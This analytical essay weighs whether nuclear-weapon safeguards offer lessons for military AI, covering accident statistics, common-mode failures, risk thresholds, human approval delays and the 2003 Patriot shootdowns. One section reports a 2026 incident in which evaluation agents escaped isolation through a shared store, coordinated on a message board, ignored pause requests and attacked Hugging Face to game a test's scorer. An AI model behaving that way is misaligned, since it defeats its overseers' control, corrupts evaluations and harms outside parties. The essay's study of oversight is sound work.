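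The end of the Cold War is a rival explanation for the progress after 1990. Weaver describes attention shifting at that point from the Soviet threat to costs, modernization and shrinking the stockpile responsibly. Mello, writing for an activist group that opposed new weapons work, argues that retirements and changes in handling mostly settled the Drell panel's concerns. Treaties and presidents cut the arsenal, which removed old weapons, and bombers came off alert in 1991. Weapons could be retired without any commander changing his mind about safety devices. The record therefore shows that the services came to tolerate safeguards, but it is much less clear whether anyone persuaded them.

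### What the absence of a detonation can show

The argument from the nuclear record holds only if the safeguards did some good. Nobody has observed that benefit directly, because what they were meant to prevent has never happened.

The 32 accidents that Donnell counts are weak evidence of safety, even though none produced a nuclear detonation. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of the 32 produced one. Showing from experience alone, with the same confidence, that the risk is below one in a million per accident would take about three million accidents without a detonation. The relevant count is also lower than 32, since some early bombs did not have their nuclear material inside and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

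Comparing earlier and later years doesn't help either. No US weapon had an accidental nuclear detonation before 1977, when none had ENDS, and none has since. Serious accidents became much rarer after 1968, but ENDS can't explain that, because it only matters once an accident is under way. The end of the airborne alert flights is a more likely reason.

Luck played a part in the American safety record at least once. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro in 1961, the breakup and the fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms in one of its bombs. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, pointed out that people had found the same kind of switch turned on in other aircraft because of short circuits or human error. If the switch had been on at Goldsboro, historians would be drawing a different lesson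 about the safety of American bombs. The survivorship objection is that the favourable lesson comes from a country that had no accidental nuclear detonation.

Survivorship bias also distorts the list of safeguards, because today's weapons contain the devices that worked and spread but not the mechanism that ruined the W47.

The case for ENDS is still strong, because it rests on tests. After 1968 Sandia's safety engineers burned, crushed and shorted the components that were supposed to keep electricity away from the firing system. Weaver says the results shocked the engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches shut. The engineers kept the damaged parts in a "burned board room" and showed them to visiting officials. These experiments are good evidence that the old switches could fail in a fire and that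 a weapon needed something better. They don't show how many detonations the new devices have prevented, which may well be none.

The same gap weakens the commanders' side. The United States last used a nuclear weapon in 1945, before it had locks of this kind, so the failure commanders feared, a lock blocking a valid order, has never had a chance to occur. Deterrence survived the locks, which shows that adversaries still believed the weapons would work, but perhaps nothing more.

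### The Minuteman codes and doubts about reliability

The public record does not settle whether commanders operated with effective locks on one important weapon, the land-based Minuteman missile. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the missile's unlocking codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. In 2014, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

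If Blair is right, hundreds of missiles went years without working locks, so their readiness in that period is no evidence of how working locks affect readiness. The episode would also show that a force can comply with an order for a safeguard and still defeat its purpose. If the Air Force is right, a large force on constant alert used real codes without any known harm to its readiness, which would be some of the best evidence in favour of safeguards.

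In the launch procedure that AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists describe, a crew needs an enable code, and crews in two separate control centres must turn their keys and switches before a missile will fly. Other crews in the squadron can interrupt the sequence by removing the code. This protects against a rogue crew that wants to launch, but the Air Force accepts the risk that a rogue crew could instead block a valid order for some time.

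Participants in the same workshop disagreed about whether some new safety features would reduce confidence that the weapons work. They disagreed mostly about changes inside the nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear explosion. Engineers can test switches and batteries by the hundred and calculate a failure rate. They cannot do that with the package because the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Planners treat the package's reliability as 100%. Some participants thought aggressive changes to it were unwise. Others replied that past tests and better computer models left enough margin to make changes safely. Mello goes further and says upgrades will reduce reliability because nobody can test the new designs.

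This argument is serious but narrow. It does not apply to ENDS or to improvements in guarding and transport, which do not change the package. Several participants wanted more attention to measures outside the package for that reason, and because they would take months or years, while changing the packages across the whole stockpile would take decades. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the difference between a safeguard that engineers can test separately, such as a rule that a drone must not leave a given area, and a change to the model itself that may affect its behaviour in ways nobody has checked.

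### The lesson that AI safety writers draw

Some people who write about AI safety find this history encouraging, mainly because a military under great pressure still accepted safeguards. The United States spent billions on security, installed codes in hundreds of silos and required two people for critical tasks, even though each of these made the arsenal harder to use. These writers compare such measures with the restrictions that developers might put around a powerful AI system, which also give up some usefulness for safety. They reason that if the Strategic Air Command could accept this trade in the middle of the Cold War, the objection "it will slow us down" need not end the discussion about AI.

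Those who think the nuclear record favours safeguards also stress how much depended on particular people. Someone had to think of stronglinks and weaklinks, and engineers then had to advocate for them for years and have their evidence ready when a senator finally turned up. On this account, technical work on AI safeguards is worth doing long before anyone in authority wants it.

The same writers acknowledge that safety measures arrived more slowly than they should have, often only after an accident. They add that AI may differ so much from a bomb that the absence of a nuclear disaster is a poor guide to AI. They are mostly concerned with catastrophes from very capable AI, so their argument needs some adjusting before it applies to a targeting assistant that asks for confirmation.

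Even after this adjustment, the nuclear record offers advice about design. The Air Force's three conditions apply fairly directly to AI. A military is likely to accept a safeguard that works with its existing equipment, adds no step for the operator and is paid for from someone else's budget. A check that runs in the background while an analyst reads the output could meet all three conditions. A human approval step always adds a task, so by this reasoning it will face the same resistance as the locks did, and its supporters will probably need an order from a civilian with the authority to give one.

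Civilian leaders in the Department of War currently favour removing requirements over imposing them. Walske set his limits in a letter to another official, and no statute required them. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by statute.

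## The case that the comparison misleads: many systems and no single catastrophic failure

Walske could set his limits in a letter because its readers all knew which event he meant. A nuclear weapon either detonates or it doesn't, and the United States knew how many it had and where it kept them. Sceptics of the comparison doubt that anyone could write such a letter about military AI. A language model might summarize intelligence reports in one office, order spare parts in another and help plan a cyber operation in a third, while quite different software steers a drone. These systems' failures range from a bad summary to a strike on the wrong people, and most look like the ordinary mistakes of headquarters staff.

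### Who questions the comparison and who defends it

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary, rejects the comparison for three reasons. Nuclear technology has one use that dominates world politics, while AI has many, including military ones such as logistics, intelligence and predicting when equipment will need repair. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can withhold, and AI has no ingredient as easy to control. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary concludes that AI isn't a weapon and that governments should work through the kinds of bodies that already regulate drugs and aviation.

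Much of this is an argument against copying the treaties that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Whether a country can obtain uranium has no bearing on whether a lock will jam on a weapon it already owns. But the point about generality does matter for safeguards. Klyman and Piliero (2024) develop it in *AI and the A-bomb*, where they list ten similarities and ten differences between the two technologies and judge the differences more significant. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, which gives inspectors a clear threshold to monitor. AI has no such threshold. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so a safeguard that blocked the harmful ability would also block the useful one.

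The comparison also has defenders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear arms control as their main model. They think the stakes are comparable, that the Cold War offers the longest record of hostile powers learning to check on each other, and that AI researchers already share some intuitions about deterrence. The last reason makes the comparison convenient but doesn't show that it is accurate. They also report three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and doesn't need huge facilities, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

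The Modern War Institute at West Point takes a middle position. It finds Cold War thinking about deterrence useful if applied with care, but points out that nuclear security essentially means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Its article is mostly about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, so it offers little guidance on a targeting assistant.

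Most of these writers are thinking of treaties and rivalry between states. When a military fits a device to its own equipment, the sceptics' case depends on more practical questions: what the device is meant to prevent, whether anyone would notice a failure, and where the device would go.

### What a numerical limit would apply to

The safety of AI depends heavily on what people use it for. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives examples from Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, though such models are less accurate in Arabic. Another program used data on nearby phones to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or for children who had none.

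A mistranslated sentence is a small failure on its own, but it can help put somebody on a list of targets. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that such errors build up along a kill chain. If five steps are each right 95% of the time and nobody catches a mistake, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time. Because no translator is perfect, a limit on mistranslations would have to allow many of them. Limiting wrongful strikes instead might let a bad translator pass, since several other programs and people are involved between the translation and the strike.

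A numerical risk limit is easier to set where AI is involved in nuclear command. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article in War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that countries keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million per year, whatever mix of AI and older technology their command systems use. They model this on nuclear power regulation. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, and it left engineers some freedom in how to meet it.

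Saltini and Pan would check compliance with an event tree, which starts with an error and traces what happens if each protection fails. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI system reports a missile attack that isn't happening about once a year. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, operators then miss it one time in 100, and leaders act on the false warning one time in 100. The chance of an accidental launch is then one in a million per year, ten times the proposed limit. Designers would have to add a better check or take the AI out of that role.

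Multiplying the chances like this is valid only if the figure for each check is still 1 in 100 after the previous one has failed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article by the security scholar Herbert Lin, describes how, in November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, supplying it with the data a real attack would have produced. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor readings would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because only somebody looking beyond the sensors could have found the mistake. Adding sensors that read from the same tape would not have helped.

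Saltini and Pan admit that human and organizational failures are hard to quantify, and that governments may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence. Their proposal also supports the sceptics in one respect. It has a clear event to limit because it takes that event from nuclear weapons, and it would not cover the phone data in Gaza or a drone that hits the wrong truck.

### The dispute over risk thresholds

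Khlaaf and Myers West think limits should be set despite the difficulty. They argue that risk thresholds in national security, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act, are getting weaker because AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over setting them. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry. They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered the numerical study of risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave others to decide how much to accept.

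They argue that two things undermine that division of labour. Companies cite a race with China and speculative threats to human survival as reasons to adopt AI quickly. Companies also use established safety terms more loosely. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. AI companies have applied the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a number or defining a catastrophe. An official who approves military equipment could mistake such a document for a safety case in the older, stricter sense.

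Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the average human's performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They prefer measures such as Safety Integrity Levels, a scale for systems that protect against hazards. A system at the strictest of the four levels fails at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while one at the lowest may fail up to once in ten. This answers part of the sceptics' objection, because even if military AI has no single event that everyone fears, a force could set a strict limit for software that can release a weapon and a loose one for software that forecasts demand for tyres.

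Their evidence that standards have already fallen is weaker than their argument about who should set them. The evidence mostly concerns terminology and procedures, and they do not compare a military AI system's measured failure rate with a limit it should have met. A developer that doesn't know how customers will use its model has some reason to test it in general terms. The military has less excuse, since it knows what it is buying the model for. Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, issued nine months after their paper, is close to what they warned about.

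Khlaaf and Myers West call the parallel between AI and nuclear weapons largely unfounded because AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon. But they still want military AI to meet the kind of limits that engineers developed for nuclear systems. Someone can therefore reject the comparison and still keep the practice of agreeing on a tolerable failure rate before using a system.

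### Reform without a disaster

The Thule accident gave Walske his opportunity, and Klyman and Piliero trace nuclear governance as a whole to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, so Klyman and Piliero can only hope that governments will act without a similar catastrophe. Rules can take a long time to change even after a famous accident. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, investigators recommended wider use of numerical risk assessment. Saltini and Pan date the resulting policy statement to 1995, 16 years after the accident.

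An AI disaster may never be so recognizable. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, likens the danger more to nuclear winter than to nuclear war, and objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear strike. Harm in a war would also have several possible causes. If a missile hits the wrong house, the fault might lie with a mistranslated call, an old map or a tired analyst, and investigators may not be able to separate them. Secrecy makes this harder, because companies keep the details of their models confidential and armed forces classify how they use them.

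Nuclear events leave better evidence than AI failures do. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, as the Modern War Institute recounts, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it. There is no equivalent way to detect that a translation program has started to make more mistakes.

But people can count frequent small failures, an advantage nuclear engineers never had. Suppose a force uses an AI tool 10,000 times in a month, checks every result and finds 100 serious errors. The error rate is then about 1%, probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. If a safeguard cuts the rate to 0.5%, the next month's figures will show it. Nuclear accidents were too rare to test stronglinks that way. Having many small failures instead of a single dramatic one removes one source of pressure for reform but makes it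 easier to find out whether a reform works. This only helps if the force checks the results, and even then it will learn little about failures too rare to appear in the count.

### Where a lock could go

A permissive action link is part of a particular weapon. AI models spread more easily than weapons because people can download them. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Once a developer releases a model openly, other people can copy it indefinitely and remove its guardrails by training it on a little more data. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has said the United States and its competitors need to find "the permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that each side would want the other to have. He describes what the technology should achieve, but not in enough detail for anyone to build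 it.

Even within the nuclear forces, AI could be spread across many systems. Lin points out that AI is just another way of programming a computer, so it could appear anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that already uses one. He describes uses ranging from autocompleting words as someone types to suggesting options to a commander in wartime. The American system for commanding nuclear forces consists of more than 250 separate systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space, according to the Modern War Institute.

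The sceptics overstate this difficulty for weapons. A military can put the lock on the missile itself, at the point where a computer's output becomes a physical action. The lock then works the same way whether one model or 20 contributed to the decision, and it stays in place when a model is replaced. Klyman and Piliero similarly suggest that agreements between countries should restrict conduct instead of technology. Their example is the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which limited how close ships could come to each other but not what either navy could build. A rule that a drone may not leave a given area would likewise apply whatever models the drone used.

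The sceptics are right that one kind of lock won't cover all military uses of AI. A lock on a missile does nothing about a bad target list, because an authorized officer will unlock the missile in good faith. Much of military AI has no equivalent of a firing circuit to lock. A misleading intelligence summary does harm when someone reads it, and the best a force can do is check the summary or limit what people may do based on it.

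### One expected failure, or 10,000 at once

The remaining claim is that military AI has no catastrophic failure mode, because its failures are many and small. That depends on how the failures are related. Suppose a force uses AI 10,000 times, and each use has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure. The force should expect one failure on average. If the failures are independent, there will be more than five only about 0.06% of the time.

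Now suppose the uses all rely on one model, and the only danger is a hidden fault in it. The chance that the fault is triggered is the same one in 10,000, but if it is, every use fails. The expected number of failures is still one (10,000 failures multiplied by a chance of one in 10,000), so the average does not show the risk of this common-mode failure.

| Outcome in 10,000 uses | Independent failures | One shared fault |
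|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| No failures | 37% | 99.99% |
| More than five failures | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| More than ten failures | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| All 10,000 fail | Practically impossible | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared fault makes a modest cluster of failures less likely and a total failure enormously more likely. It also makes the system look safer in testing. If testers run 10,000 trials under the same assumptions, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure when failures are independent, but they will almost certainly see none when failures come from a shared fault, so a clean record is nearly three times as likely for the system with the shared fault.

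Bill Stevens complained that the old nuclear odds lacked a unit, and the one in 10,000 figure needs one too. If the force makes its 10,000 uses every day, and each day carries a separate one in 10,000 chance of the fault, the chance of at least one fault in ten years is about 31%. An enemy who discovers what triggers the fault can trigger it on the day of an attack.

The claim that AI has no catastrophic failure mode is true only of systems that fail separately, or whose failures do little harm even when they coincide. Some vehicles will stand idle if 10,000 forecasts of spare parts are wrong on the same morning, but a fleet may be lost if every drone defending it fails at once. The danger arises when many systems share a component and are all needed at the same time for a job.

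Buying models from several companies reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee that the models will fail independently. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found similar results. These simulations don't show how a model would behave inside a real command system, but they suggest that models from competing companies can share a bad tendency, perhaps because the companies train them on similar material.

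One difference from nuclear weapons remains. A detonation is over before anyone can react, but a fault in an AI model may take hours to do its damage. If the fault would cause 10,000 failures and staff switch the model off after the first 50, they prevent the other 9,950, and the supplier may be able to correct the software. This difference matters less the longer staff take to notice the fault.

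### The Hugging Face incident

A non-military incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about both points. It happened during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could hack, and the victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The two main accounts are *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

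OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. Each was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages there. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

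OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. METR says that some tasks were impossible by mistake. Similar models stuck on similar tasks looked for similar ways to cheat, and the message board then let them divide the work and adopt each other's goals. Seven hundred agents attacked one company within a few days, which is not the pattern independent errors would produce.

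Unlike the fault in the table, where every copy fails by itself, this bad behaviour spread from agent to agent, and it reached only a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. OpenAI also describes agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. Even so, METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone, a danger that testing each agent separately would miss.

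People were also slow to notice. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that was. Staff rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Staff who took that long would not have stopped the model in the earlier example after 50 bad results.

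Both accounts have limits. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied their data and could remove confidential details from their report. They had so much material that they used AI agents to analyse most of it, though they say those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, in a test that rewarded breaking into software. The accounts show that agents can fail together even when their developer has designed them to work separately, but they don't give a failure rate for a military system.

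The incident also suggests that reform does not require a disaster. Nobody died, and by OpenAI's account the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI still called it a "warning shot", locked away the model most responsible, delayed some of its training and began to tighten the isolation and monitoring of its agents. It could act quickly because it owned the models, the computers and the test. A military that buys its models from several companies and runs them on other companies' computers would need many more people to agree to such changes.

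## Whether human approval and limits on autonomy slow the response

A person who had to approve every command would probably have noticed the attack on Hugging Face as it began. But with so many agents running, most would have spent the test waiting for approval. Commanders have much the same worry about human approval steps, since a person who can check one decision quickly enough may be far too slow to check hundreds.

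Human approval and limits on autonomy sometimes do slow the response. Whether approval causes a delay often depends less on how long one approval takes than on where it falls in the sequence of steps and how many decisions reach the same person.

### When a wait costs time

Latency is the time a safeguard adds between a request or detection and the action. It lengthens the response only if it falls on the critical path. When two tasks can run side by side, the total is

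total time = the longer of the two tasks + everything that has to follow them.

Suppose a bomber crew needs three minutes to authenticate an order, or confirm that it comes from the national command authority, and two minutes to enter the code for a permissive action link, the coded lock on the weapon. If two people can do these jobs at the same time, the crew finishes both in three minutes and the lock adds no time. If the crew has to authenticate the order first, the lock adds two minutes, but the aircraft may still be hours from its target and the crew can enter the code on the way. The lock delays the attack only if the code arrives late or the crew must use the weapon almost immediately.

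Approving a target is harder to overlap with other work, because nobody can approve a target until the system has found it. If finding a target takes 20 minutes and approving it takes 40 seconds, approval is about 3% of the total time. If AI cuts the search to 20 seconds, the same 40 seconds becomes two thirds of the total. This may be why approval steps attract more complaints as the rest of the system gets faster.

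Human review can sometimes take place while a weapon travels to its target. If a drone needs four minutes to reach a target after finding it, the operator can study the picture for those four minutes without delaying the strike. An interceptor that must launch within seconds leaves no time for a comparable review.

Limits on autonomy cause a different kind of delay. A limit on where a drone may attack adds almost no delay while the drone stays inside the permitted area, because its computer can check its position against the boundary in a fraction of a second. When the drone reaches the boundary, it has to return home or request a larger area, and this slows the response. A commander can make such delays rare by setting a larger area at the start, but the limit then gives less protection.

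### A queue of targets

Suppose a system finds a new target every 50 seconds and one officer needs 60 seconds to approve or reject each. After an hour, 72 targets have arrived, the officer has handled 60, and 12 are waiting. The newest will wait about 12 minutes for a decision, although each decision takes only one minute. After five hours, the wait grows to about an hour.

The problem is throughput, the number of decisions the force can make in an hour. Cutting each approval by ten seconds would stop the queue from growing, but so would several changes that leave the officer at least a minute to think.

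| Arrangement | Officer time needed for 72 targets | Waiting after an hour | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, 60 seconds each | 72 minutes | 12 | Speed |
| Two officers, 60 seconds each | 36 minutes per officer | None to speak of | A second trained officer |
| One officer, targets in pairs, 75 seconds a pair | 45 minutes | None to speak of | Separate attention to each target |
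| One officer, with half the targets authorized in advance | 36 minutes | None to speak of | Any human look at half the targets |

These figures assume that targets arrive at even intervals, which is unlikely in combat. Suppose one officer speeds up to an average of 45 seconds per target, enough for 80 an hour, and 72 arrive each hour. If they arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, the usual queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly seven minutes. Adding a second officer who works at the same pace and takes targets from the same queue cuts the average wait to about 11 seconds. These waits are rough estimates because the formula assumes a particular kind of randomness. A force that runs its approvers close to full capacity will see long delays and may blame the approval step when the cause is a shortage of staff.

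An enemy can also overload the approval queue on purpose. If 20 attack drones arrive together, an officer who takes a minute for each will get to the last one after 19 minutes. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 57 kilometres in that time. Taking the nearest drones first and calling in more officers both help, but a large enough attack will still exceed what the officers can approve one by one.

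### What the Pentagon's directive requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out, although officials, researchers and foreign leaders often say it does. Horowitz worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official, so he knows the text well but also has a stake in defending it.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, the weapon can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. It sets out how the Department of Defense may approve such weapons rather than banning them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, "appropriate" is a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment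 for every weapon and situation. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where to switch a weapon on, what it may attack and for how long, without approving any individual shot.

The confusion is understandable because officials keep promising a human in the loop, but the department can change that practice without changing the directive.

Most of the delay the directive imposes comes long before combat, in the reviews before development and fielding. Each review needs the approval of three officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. A slow review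 could leave troops without a weapon they need, but it can't slow the firing of a weapon they already have.

For a weapon that an operator supervises, the directive sets a kind of time limit on the operator, who must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a missile takes 15 seconds to reach its target and the operator needs 20 to notice a mistake and react, the operator cannot stop the missile in time.

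The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a program that only draws up lists of targets probably falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat kill-chain software as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". The extension could add delay at a stage the directive does not currently cover.

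The rules may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, orders an update to the directive and calls for a yearly review. The update was due in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the best available guide to current policy. The memorandum says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it neither requires nor forbids approval of each target.

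A Senate committee has tried to define what human judgment involves. Its bill would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something fails, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The system would also have to record how it selected targets. A weapon could meet all these requirements and still fire without human approval, but the records would be useful because they could show how long people took to intervene.

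### Missile defence and the two Patriot shootdowns

Missile defence is the hardest case for requiring a person to approve every shot. A cruise missile detected 24 kilometres from a ship and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 80 seconds. If eight missiles come at once and each approval takes 15 seconds, the approvals alone take two minutes. Michael's scenario of a missile attack with 90 seconds to respond raises the same difficulty.

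Armed forces deal with this delay by approving a mode of operation ahead of time. A commander authorizes the system to fire at anything that meets certain criteria, such as speed, height and direction, within a given area and period. The system can then fire without waiting for further approval. The commander has time to think about the criteria, but nobody examines the particular object the system is about to destroy.

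The Patriot, an American air defence system, can either wait for an operator to approve each shot or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the classification criteria were too broad. The Tornado also did not answer the electronic query that distinguishes friend from foe, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other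 units could have given them.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So people made the decision, and a longer delay would probably have saved two lives. But if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew.

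On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had been misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers were on standby and could not fire. A commander ordered them to ready so that they could respond if necessary, but the system was in automatic mode, and it launched. If Scharre's account is right, the officers had authorized a shot without realizing it. Unlike approval for each target, advance authorization carries this danger because the people on duty may forget, or never learn, what someone has already permitted.

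The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that air defence units shared too little information about what was in the sky. It also criticized how people operated the Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this arrangement suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were sparse. It wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

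The procedures were badly suited to that war. According to the board's report, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. Even with an error rate that low, obeying the system automatically can be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

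The board also judged that the Patriots had succeeded in eight of their nine engagements against ballistic missiles, the task they were designed for, and had probably succeeded in the ninth. Nobody can say whether a missile would have got through if people had taken longer over each shot. But there were only nine missiles in a month, so the argument that human approval would limit how many missiles crews could engage was much weaker than it would have been in the war the Army had trained them for.

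That suggests changing the mode as the threat changes. A force could require approval for each shot while attacks are rare and many of its own aircraft are flying, then switch to advance authorization when a barrage begins. But switching takes time and can be done incorrectly, which is roughly what happened on 2 April. A narrower authorization may be safer. For example, a commander could allow automatic fire at objects on a ballistic trajectory but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. Even this would not have saved the F/A-18, because the Patriot system misidentified it as a ballistic missile.

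### Measured and asserted delay

People who say that approval steps are too slow for modern war rarely say how long those steps take. NDTV reports that the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Both are forecasts, and the first is qualified by "may". The doctrine also states that forces should avoid relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same story.

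The best-documented delays are in getting equipment to the troops. Hegseth's September memorandum on drone defences called for legal reviews of such weapons within ten days. Anyone who had waited 30 days for an approval was to tell Hegseth's front office, according to ExecutiveGov. These details come from the original memorandum. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department issued a revised version in November. Waiting a month for permission to field a jammer threatens readiness, but it isn't a delay in combat.

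The closest thing to a published figure for approval speed comes from Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). An officer involved in the targeting work of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told her that the person in charge could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and proposes targets, and 30 without it. That is one every 45 seconds instead of one every two minutes, so AI had sped up the approval as well as the search. But the figure is an officer's estimate, "as many as" suggests a good hour, and it doesn't show how many of the 80 were mistakes.

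Manson also reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The person signing off spent less than half as long checking a system that made more mistakes than the soldiers did. Those accuracy figures are from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do much better.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven in an exercise could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison doesn't show how long each approval took, but a force that saves that many staff could presumably spare a second approver to shorten the queue.

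The US Air Force has compared people with software in a series of exercises called DASH. In one, in 2025, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans of attack, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force, reporting on its own programme, said that in a later exercise human teams took around 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, while the best software worked up to 90% faster and 97% of its plans were viable.

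These results support using AI in planning, but they are weak evidence against requiring human approval. Even if a commander spent five minutes checking the software's plan, planning and checking together would take about a third of the 16 minutes that people needed.

Accounts of the 2026 war with Iran add little evidence about how long approval takes. Admiral Cooper did not specify which processes AI had cut to seconds, and his count of targets can't be converted into minutes per approval without knowing how many officers shared the work. According to NDTV, the Pentagon opened an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base. NDTV did not report that AI chose the target or that anyone rushed the approval, so the strike can't be used as evidence for either side.

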